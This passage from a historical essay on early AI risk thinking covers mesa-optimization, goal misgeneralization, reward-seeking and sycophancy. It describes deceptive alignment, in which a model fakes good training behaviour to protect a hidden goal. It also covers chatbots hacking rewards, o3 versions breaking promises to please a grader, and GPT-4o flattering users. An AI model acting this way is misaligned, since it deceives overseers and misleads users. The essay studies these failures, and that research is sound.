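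Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, took a middle position in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal is too shallow to capture what people want. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form reliable abstract concepts, so a superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces because that was its goal, but not because it had confused them with happy people.

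Readers still disagree about whether Yudkowsky mainly worried that a machine would fail to learn what people mean by happiness, or that it would learn this and have no reason to act on it. His own writing supports both readings. He told Hibbard in 2006 that a superintelligence could certainly distinguish smiley faces from smiles. In 2008 he called the real problem "one of communication", because no training examples can convey all the boundaries of a category such as "good". Neural networks have since learned many complicated human concepts from data, which makes the communication problem look easier than it did then, but does not settle whether a system will act on the concepts it has learned.

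In the same essay he underestimated what networks could do. He ridiculed the idea of training a neural network to play chess using winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero on the results of games it played against itself, and it beat the strongest chess program then available, though it combined its network with a search through possible moves.

### The tank classifier

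In both the chapter and the essay, Yudkowsky supported his case with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had kept back. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. Someone had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

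The first test could not reveal the mistake because its photographs came from the same two batches as the training photographs. Researchers call the later change a *distribution shift*, meaning that the situations in which a model is used differ from those in its training. Yudkowsky drew the general lesson that success in training gives no statistical guarantee of success once the context changes.

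Yudkowsky warned that the story of the tank-finding neural network might not be true, and it probably isn't. Gwern collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on when it happened (the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War) and on what misled the network (clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed). The story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Fredkin told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that he had suggested from the audience that a tank-finding network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

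Gwern suspects the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who in 1964 published a method for recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. Their research group was already using a technique that removes differences in overall brightness, so Fredkin's guess may well have been wrong. The Army then classified the project's final reports, and nobody publicly corrected the story.

The problem is real, and computer vision researchers had begun to measure it. In a 2011 test that Gwern cites, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a program to recognize cars in one collection of photographs. It scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another, a large drop but far from the complete failure in the legend. The story had also circulated among AI teachers and critics for years before Yudkowsky used it, so he did not discover the risk of learning the wrong feature. He added the idea that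 a machine might learn its values in the same way.

### Evolution as a training process

In a series of essays in 2007, including *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* and *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote about natural selection, a process that had actually produced intelligent agents. It favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so if one thinks of it as a designer, reproduction was its only aim. The people it produced get hungry, fall in love and enjoy sweet food, because those desires usually led to more descendants in the conditions in which they evolved. But people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, and before the twentieth century nobody had the concept of genetic fitness.

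When conditions changed, the desires and the aim came apart. People now use contraception, and they eat more sugar than is good for them. Those who understand evolution perfectly well do not start trying to maximize their descendants. The comparison with machine learning runs as follows:

| Evolution | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training program |
| Number of surviving descendants | Score in training |
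| Hunger, love and other human desires | The trained system's own aims |
| A world with contraception and cheap sugar | Situations the system meets after training |

This is stronger evidence than the tank story because nobody doubts that it happened. It shows that selecting hard for one result can produce an agent that pursues others. But it is a single case and gives no estimate of how often training will do the same. Developers also have more control than natural selection had. They choose the training examples, can stop and start again, and adjust a network's parameters directly, whereas genes only guide how a brain develops.

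### The meeting of October 2013

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed these questions on 27 October 2013 with three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford (MIRI, 2014). Amodei had trained as a physicist and had not yet taken a job in AI. He later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

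MIRI (2014) also released a transcript that its staff had edited and paraphrased, so the wording may not always be the speaker's. In it, Muehlhauser says the easiest and fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought anyone who cared about safety from the beginning would build something very different, just as engineers design autopilot software differently from programs that only have to work most of the time.

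MIRI's leaders had considered machine learning before they chose mathematics. They expected it to succeed and thought the resulting systems would be very hard to make safe. Yudkowsky knew of no technique that could take a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" and make it friendly afterwards, and he was not counting on one. Chatbot developers now attempt something close to this when they train a general language model first and shape its behaviour later.

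Yudkowsky was less well informed about the state of the field. He said in MIRI's transcript that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished deep belief networks, a newer type, from the older networks. He remembered the older networks' supporters as proud of not understanding them. This was a year after a deep neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin.

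Yudkowsky accepted some uses of learning. Amodei asked him to imagine that Google had built a system that could see about as well as a person, using statistical methods that nobody fully understood, and asked whether he would put it inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would, as long as the learning algorithm itself was well understood and the system only supplied beliefs about the world. He became nervous when a learned system chose actions, especially when those actions included changes to its own program. Machine learning at its 2013 level of power seemed basically fine to him, but the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon did not.

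#### Can a record of good behaviour prove anything?

Steinhardt argued that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky accepted statistics within limits. If 1,000 balls drawn from a well-mixed barrel all turned out fine, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty. But 10,000 trials in a simulation followed by one in the real world are not draws from the same barrel. He called this the problem of *context change* and expected it to be worst when an AI became superintelligent, because many things would then change for the first time.

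Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it reached human level.

Yudkowsky returned to the example of smiles, describing an AI that at first can only make people smile by making them happy. Its programmers watch it do this 10,000 times. Then it gains the power to manufacture smiley faces directly, and it does that instead. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei found it strange that a system that knew in such detail what makes people happy would have such a crude goal, and asked why programmers would design it that way. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers "didn't know" what its goal was, only how it had behaved.

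In the paperclip story, programmers write down a bad goal, but here they infer the goal from good behaviour and get it wrong. This problem arises more directly in a system whose parameters come from training than in one with a written utility function. In the published summary, Steinhardt and Amodei said this class of failures seemed implausible to them.

#### Beliefs and values

Amodei also asked why Yudkowsky did not worry about errors in an AI's model of the world. An AI trained inside a game, for example, might carry false assumptions into the world outside it. Yudkowsky said that this did not sound like an AI that could end the world. In MIRI's transcript he explains that "reality bites back" against false beliefs. A machine that predicts that things fall upwards will be wrong, and will either correct itself or stop working. Nothing similar corrects a bad value, because if an error changes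 10% of an AI's utility function, the other 90% contains no sign of the error and no prediction fails.

Amodei drew a hopeful conclusion from the same facts. He reasoned that if most dangerous AIs would make crippling mistakes about the world before they could become a threat, a system that works might tend to be safe. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought an AI had to work in order to be safe, but that a working AI could still be unsafe.

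His distinction helps explain why the early thinkers paid so little attention to systems that are wrong about the world. To someone looking for an irreversible catastrophe, an AI with false beliefs seems too incompetent to matter. This view leaves out AI systems that people find valuable enough to keep using despite their mistakes. In those cases, users rather than developers bear the consequences of the mistakes.

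#### What people approve of

Steinhardt suggested that any capable AI would form a concept of what people want, because it would need one to predict what they do. Yudkowsky agreed that it would learn what people approve of, but said that this category would "include all the ways you fool humans". To predict approval accurately, the AI would have to include flattery, emotional appeals and misleading wording. Steinhardt thought a clever system would separate the different reasons people agree to things, and that one of them would correspond to their actual desires, though the system might not treat that one as special.

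This is the closest anyone at the meeting came to predicting *sycophancy*, the tendency of today's chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. But Yudkowsky was thinking of a superintelligence that manipulates people to achieve some other goal. He did not predict that weak systems would flatter their users, or suggest checking whether they did.

Amodei suggested using human feedback to make AI safe. An AI could explain its output, and people could tell it whether the steps made sense, so that it kept learning about human values from them. Karnofsky objected that the discussion assumed someone would write one utility function and start the machine, when there might be many chances to test it first. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky's reaction to people who relied on human oversight was "You're doomed, it will manipulate you". Steinhardt objected more mildly that using people to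 supervise an AI was not yet a concrete plan.

#### Looking inside

Yudkowsky and Amodei came closest to agreeing on the importance of understanding what goes on inside an AI. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because this understanding was easier to reach. Amodei called this the centre of the whole debate. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because he thought AI researchers look for methods that work before trying to understand them, and that when a method is hard to understand, they give up and use it anyway.

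Yudkowsky correctly predicted an ordinary failure of a learned system but did not think it worth pursuing. For a chapter on the ethics of AI that Bostrom was writing, he imagined a bank whose neural network refuses loans to people with typically black names. The bank has forbidden the network to consider race, but the network uses something correlated with race instead. Yudkowsky said that something very similar had since happened, though he considered the example "extremely crude and basic".

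In notes of a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt said he would explain the need for AI safety through ordinary failures, by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems do. He reasoned that people were coming to rely on more and more autonomous systems, so engineers would have to learn how to avoid unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar explanation, but that some people were not excited by it.

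### Optimization daemons and inner alignment

Around 2016, Yudkowsky described *optimization daemons* on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. The term gave a name to the lesson he had drawn from evolution, that optimizing a system hard enough can turn it into an optimizer itself. Human beings are the standard example, because natural selection produced minds that plan and pursue their own goals.

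Evan Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a more precise theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), written with support from MIRI. His coauthors included Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, who had led the work on logical induction. They called a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training program is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches for parameters that score well. Sometimes the model it produces is also an optimizer, and they called such a model a *mesa-optimizer*.

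There are then two objectives to compare:

- The *training objective* (their term was "base objective") is the score that the training program tries to improve.
- The *learned objective* (or "mesa-objective") is what the finished model searches for when it chooses what to do.

Suppose a program gets a reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green sign hangs over the exit in every training maze. The training objective is to reach the exit, but the learned objective might be to reach the green sign, since both earn a perfect score in training. In a new maze with the sign at a dead end, a program that learned to reach the sign will skillfully navigate to the dead end, even though nobody made a mistake in choosing the reward.

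Hubinger and colleagues used the term *inner alignment* for the task of making the learned objective match the training objective. *Outer alignment* is the task of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Hibbard's machine would fail at outer alignment if its designers rewarded smiles when they wanted happiness, and at inner alignment if they rewarded happiness and the machine learned to pursue smiles. The tank network fits neither description well, since it sorted pictures and did not search for ways to achieve a goal.

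They also described *deceptive alignment*, in which a model scores well to protect a different objective from further training. Suppose the maze program will go through 10 more training runs and then 1,000 runs in use. If it heads for a misplaced green sign in the first training run, training may change its objective, and it would then reach only that one sign. If it heads for the exit in all 10 runs, it can keep its objective and reach 1,000 signs later. This plan makes sense only if the program's objective covers future runs and the program can predict that training could change that objective and will eventually end.

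Bostrom's treacherous turn follows the same logic, but he started with an AI that already had a bad goal. Hubinger and colleagues explained how training might produce the goal and then fail to remove it. In 2008, a reader of *Magical Categories* made much the same point in a comment about Hibbard's machine. The reader argued that the machine would behave well early on mainly to trick its programmers, because the smiles it could get by pleasing them would be trivial compared with those it could manufacture later.

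The theory depends on trained networks containing a search of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might favour search because a search can handle new situations that stored responses do not cover, but they reported no experiment that found one in a network. A model may also behave as if it has the wrong aim without any internal search, for example because it has learned many habits that together lead it to green signs.

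### Why the ideas stayed untested

Experiments came long after the idea. Yudkowsky wrote about evolution in 2007 and Hubinger's group defined inner alignment in 2019, but researchers didn't begin to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in small game-playing systems until about 2021. Much simpler tests of the same idea had been possible for years. In 2011, Torralba and Efros measured a distribution shift using only photographs and a standard learning program.

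MIRI's small staff and limited experience with machine learning affected which problems it studied, but Yudkowsky also wanted problems that were "crisp" enough for other people to work on. According to MIRI's transcript of the 2013 meeting, he said that such problems were extremely hard to find, and he valued the Löbian obstacle for this quality even though he did not consider it a big obstacle to AI. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could acquire a utility function that it did not know at the start, but he too posed this as a theoretical question about a machine with unlimited computing power.

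Yudkowsky's own argument about context change also made experiments look less useful, because if good behaviour in a weak system is no evidence of how a powerful one will behave, a successful test proves very little. But nobody in the transcript proposes testing whether a small program would keep its skills and pursue the wrong aim as soon as its surroundings changed. If one had, Steinhardt and Amodei would have had a reason to stop calling such failures implausible.

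## Which failures of learned models got little early attention?

Yudkowsky described in 2007 how an optimizing process can produce agents with the wrong aim, but nobody at MIRI tested the idea on a learned model. Other failures never came up in the early group's writing, or came up mainly among computer scientists who were not working on human extinction. To say that the early thinkers "missed" a failure can therefore mean three things:

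- *Never named*: nobody in the group described the failure.
- *Named but not researched*: someone in the group described it, but nobody there investigated how it arises in real learning systems.
- *Researched elsewhere*: people outside the AI risk community were already studying it.

If nobody had named a failure, the reason may be that no system yet behaved that way. But the early group's training or priorities are a likelier explanation for why it gave little attention to a failure that other researchers were already studying, since the problem was visible at the time. The table shows whether anyone could have studied each failure before about 2012, when deep learning took off.

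| Failure | How the early group missed it | Could anyone have studied it before about 2012? |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle perception | Researched elsewhere | Yes, and security researchers did |
| Goal misgeneralization | Named but not researched | Yes, in very simple programs |
| Seeking reward for its own sake | Named but not researched | In theory, but not in language models |
| Sycophancy | Never named in its everyday form | Partly |
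| Imitating many characters | Never named | No |
| Harm from deployed systems and concentrated power | Researched elsewhere | Yes |

### Brittle perception

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The term became widely known from 2014, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misidentify the object in a picture. Many later papers treat that work as the start of the subject. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call this a misconception and trace the research to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers get past email filters.

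Those filters were simple learned models. Suppose a filter gives each word a weight and blocks any email whose total is above 4. "Lottery" has a weight of 3 and "winner" a weight of 2, so an email with both words scores 5 and the filter blocks it. The spammer can add "meeting" and "invoice", which have weights of −1 each because they usually appear in honest email. The total falls to 3 and the email gets through. Misspelling "lottery" also works, because the filter doesn't match the misspelled word to its weight for "lottery", though a person can still read it.

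Security researchers had studied such attacks extensively before deep learning became popular. As early as 1988, Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied what happens when an opponent corrupts the training data, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether they happen during training or afterwards. In 2007 the main neural network conference held a workshop on the subject. By then spammers were putting their messages inside images and adding random noise to defeat the programs that read them. Most of the early work covered simple models like the word filter. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013, extended it to more complicated ones.

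Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove its own weaknesses before anyone could exploit them. The security researchers measured how easily an opponent could find weaknesses in real programs, and the programs' designers had to fix those weaknesses by hand after each attack.

Their results also weaken Yudkowsky's claim that reality corrects false beliefs. A classifier can be right about nearly every ordinary picture and still fail on nearly every picture an attacker chooses, so ordinary use gives its developers little reason to suspect a problem. Distribution shift can hide an error in the same way without any attacker. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray.

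Research of this kind now makes up much of the academic literature on AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and unusual data, while the smallest included the mathematical work on utility maximizers that modify themselves, tamper with their rewards or resist correction. This ranking is partly due to the method, because the reviewers searched for words such as "robust", which favours work on noise, and left out forums such as LessWrong, where the AI risk community published much of its writing.

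### Goal misgeneralization

In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended aim. Yudkowsky had described the problem by comparing it with evolution, and Hubinger's group had theorized one way it could arise. Langosco, Koch and colleagues then produced it in trained systems in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

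Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward.

1. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on many different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. It learned to reach the coin reliably.
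2. They then moved the coin to a random place in each level.
3. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training, and the agent learned the second.

An agent running right often touches the coin by accident, so the size of the effect is easy to misjudge. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

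Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

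The agents also fit the utility-maximizer model less well than the phrase "wrong goal" suggests. In the CoinRun agent, no single utility function guided both the component that chose moves and the one that estimated future reward. The first component learned to head right, while the second learned to assign high value to a particular location.

This failure was easy to repair once the researchers knew what to vary. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Developers of a general-purpose system have a harder job because they must guess which of the many features of its training will later change.

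Langosco and colleagues wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on this failure. They credited Satinder Singh and colleagues with observing in 2010 that agents with limited experience often do better when they pursue a substitute for the real goal, and with making the comparison to evolution. By 2010, Yudkowsky had been writing about evolution for three years.

A toy version of the CoinRun experiment could have run on a computer from the 1990s. A program would walk along a row of ten squares and receive two numbers, its distance from a coin and its distance from the right-hand wall. If the coin were always beside the wall in training, the numbers would rise and fall together, and the program would have no way to learn which one mattered. Moving the coin would reveal what it had learned. But the CoinRun result is persuasive because the agent's skills carried over to levels it had never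 seen, and learning such skills from screen pixels took deep learning.

### Seeking reward for its own sake

The early thinkers named wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward, and some of them expected it from any sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner. They paid less attention to what reward does inside a training algorithm. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, dates from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. After the model takes an action, the algorithm changes its parameters by this amount:

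Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a)

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, and Δθ is the change in them.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.
- R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average of recent rewards.
- π(a) is the probability that the model gives to the action it took, and ∇log π(a) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest.

Take a model with a single parameter, called a logit, that chooses between actions A and B. The probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If θ starts at 0, each action has a probability of 50%, and ∇log π(A) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The model picks A and the reward is 1. With a baseline of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2:

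- Δθ = 0.2 × (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.1
- New probability of A = 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 52.5%

The same reward would change nothing with a baseline of 1 and would make A less likely with a baseline of 2. The reward only sets the size and direction of the change. The model in this example never receives the reward as an input, and the formula does not require the finished model to want reward or even represent it.

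In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He concluded that they would lead to wireheading as systems became more intelligent, and so looked unpromising as a way to give an AI good values. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, calls this "nonsense" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He adds that Bostrom dismissed the approach that later produced RLHF, one of the main tools for making chatbots behave well.

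Turner thinks the word "reward" caused part of the confusion, because it suggests something the system enjoys. In *Dreams of AI alignment* he estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours of work to such misleading terms. Commenters agreed that these words can mislead but doubted his claim that much of the case for AI accident risk depends on them.

Bostrom's defenders reply that he had different algorithms in mind. His example was a program that learns backgammon by improving its estimate of how good each position is. Such a program picks a move because its estimate for the resulting position is high. Several of the most admired systems of the 2010s worked in a similar way, including the one DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013. AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, also searched through possible future moves for those likely to win. Turner later added a note to his 2022 essay, *Reward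 is not the optimization target*, limiting its argument to REINFORCE and related methods. Developers of language models mostly use these methods, so Turner's description fits language models better than Bostrom's does.

The defence makes Bostrom's assumption understandable but does not prove his conclusion. An Atari program that picks moves by predicted score does not represent the fact that a computer stores the score, so it could not plan to change it. Bostrom's prediction was about a much more capable system with a detailed model of the world. His defenders also point out that a model that does not pursue reward could still pursue something else that people would hate.

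Turner's 2022 essay defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A program that cheats on a test may not meet that definition. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that chatbots caught cheating have nearly always found an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers directly into their code. They rarely try to alter the reward itself. Some readers replied that recent models do pursue reward in a weaker sense, because they try to pass the test rather than do what the user wanted.

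Turner also gave up an earlier argument that a system could not learn to seek reward early in training, before it had learned what reward was. A language model is trained on text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

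*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models follow the preferences of their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

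| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues put the information in training documents because models often recognize an instruction about graders as a test. The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either figure alone. On coding tasks, the preference for the grader also tended to grow during training, though the amount varied from test to test.

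The experiment contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning doesn't tend to produce models that look for what earns reward. It does not show that o3 pursued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that satisfies its grader to protect some other aim. Turner is still right that the formula doesn't determine a model's goal, and the experiment shows why developers have to measure that goal.

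Before 2012, anyone could have noticed the gap between reward and goal by working through the REINFORCE calculation. Muehlhauser and Helm considered reinforcement learning agents that year but deliberately left them out of their discussion of superintelligence. The o3 experiment could not have been run then, because it needs a model that can absorb beliefs about its grader from documents.

### Sycophancy

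The REINFORCE formula also shows how a model can become sycophantic without wanting anything. Suppose a user asks whether a mistaken answer is correct, and a chatbot agrees or corrects the user with equal probability. Users approve of 70% of the replies that agree and 40% of the replies that correct them. Each approval gives a reward of 1. With the same learning rate and baseline as before, the average change after one reply is:

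Δθ = 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.015

That raises the probability of agreeing from 50% to about 50.4%. Over thousands of replies, the chatbot would come to agree almost every time.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the training signal that kept flattery under control. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong with the model's manner, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically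 measured sycophancy.

GPT-4o did not need a hidden goal or unusual intelligence to flatter its users, unlike the manipulative superintelligence that Yudkowsky described in 2013. Its users also judged its responses, and many of them liked praise. Researchers who start with a theory about a powerful agent pursuing a fixed aim have little reason to look for this failure.

Researchers could have studied parts of sycophancy in learned models much earlier. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass published an experiment, *Silicon Sycophants*, in which people flattered by a computer rated the computer and their own performance more highly than people given neutral comments. Around 2000 Charles Isbell and colleagues put a program called Cobot into an online chat community and let users reward or punish what it did. Nobody seems to have combined the two ideas by testing whether a program that learned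 from users' approval would learn to flatter them. A modest version of that experiment was possible, but Cobot could not discuss subjects on which flattery does most harm, such as a user's business plan or medical worries.

### Imitating many characters

In September 2022, a writer using the name janus posted the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong, arguing that the AI risk community's usual categories do not fit large language models. In their first stage of training, these models learn only to predict the next piece of a text. To predict well, a model has to continue many kinds of writing, so it may produce an angry customer's letter, a physics lecture or a villain's speech, depending on how the text begins. Janus compared the model to a simulator and the characters it produces to what a simulator simulates.

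This distinction affects where to look for a goal. A character in the text may scheme to gain power, but the same model will produce a character who does not when given a different opening. The essay also argued that training for prediction does little to encourage a model to seek power. Training scores each prediction directly and does not reward the model for steering later events, whereas a paperclip maximizer judges every action by its eventual results.

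Models still pose dangers on this view, but different ones. A developer who tests a model with one kind of text may never see the characters it would play in response to other kinds. Someone could also deliberately ask the model to play a capable and malicious character.

The argument best fits models that haven't yet been trained to act as a helpful assistant, and researchers have since studied how stable that assistant character is. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards results, which weakens the essay's reason for expecting little power-seeking. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner lists the claim that language models are "trained to predict/simulate" among phrases that can mislead. He objects to the inference that a model only predicts human values and never acts on them.

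No one could have observed this behaviour before 2012. Language models existed, and Claude Shannon had generated text from the statistics of English in the 1940s, but the models' output became incoherent within a sentence or two and could not sustain a character. The early group knew Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction, and might in principle have asked what a very good predictor of human writing would be like. But they mainly used the theory as a component of agents such as AIXI, which use prediction to pursue a goal.

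### Harm from deployed systems and concentrated power

Unfair decisions by computers had hurt people by the 1980s. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had discriminated against women and ethnic minorities by using a program to screen applicants. A staff member had designed the program to reproduce the decisions of earlier human selectors. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a general account of bias in computer systems. Yudkowsky described much the same failure in his example of a biased bank network, but he did not think it worth pursuing.

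The people who did study such harms formed a largely separate community, usually called AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In their account, safety researchers often attribute failures to badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers attribute them to institutions and data that carry older injustices into new systems.

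They also measured how far apart the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They then mapped which authors had written papers together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

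Other figures make the split look less severe. About half of the authors in the network were classed as mixed because their papers used terms from both fields. The links between the communities are concentrated in a few authors, mostly because of the shape of the network. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, but with random labels the figure is still 86.4%. Co-authorship data also don't show whether the groups read each other's work, and data from 2020 onwards cannot show how separate they were when the early agenda took shape.

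Many ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics reply that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on.

The two communities also treat power differently. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered the position of large technology companies, politics or the infrastructure that AI depends on. They argue that any forecast about AI has to begin with these conditions. Their search terms selected papers about extinction, catastrophe or uncontrollable AI, so the review would have missed work on corporate power that did not mention these topics.

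The early thinkers paid some attention to power. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a repressive world government, but he was interested in control that was total and permanent. A company that dominates a market or a police force that relies on a biased program has less power, and people may still be able to take it away. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* gives such reversible harms a low priority however many people they affect. AI risk thinkers have since moved somewhat closer to these concerns, and Turner lists the concentration of wealth and power in the owners of AI systems among his main worries.

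## What changed when machine learning researchers joined?

Security and computer vision researchers had measured failures of learned models for years without connecting them to human extinction. From 2015, more people with that kind of training began working on catastrophic risk. They had large neural networks to experiment on, and they expected claims about AI to come with measurements. According to Burden, deep learning gave people a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, which encouraged experiments in a field that had been largely theoretical before 2014.

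### The Puerto Rico conference

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Vinge among the participants. Demis Hassabis and Legg of DeepMind also attended, as did Christiano, Steinhardt, Hibbard and Ilya Sutskever, a deep learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI later that year. Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave talks in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky and Legg sat on the panel.

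Soares attended the conference for MIRI. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he wrote that fewer than five people had worked full time on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) a year earlier. He called the conference the turning point. He had expected to answer objections but found broad agreement that the problem needed work. Conn wrote in *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (2015) that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety beforehand, but nearly everyone at the conference signed an open letter calling for research on it. MIRI and FLI both had an interest in describing 2015 as a breakthrough, but the grants that followed support their account.

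Musk gave $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Bostrom's new policy centre received $1.5 million and MIRI received $300,000 directly, about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest went to people outside the early group. AI researchers could now get funding for safety problems that suited their own methods. Tom Dietterich, president of the main scientific society for AI, studied how a learning system could notice that it was failing to cope with a new situation. Manuela Veloso's team at Carnegie Mellon worked on AI systems that explain their decisions to people.

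FLI later put much of its effort into policy. In March 2026, for example, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors about the dangers of AI companion apps.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

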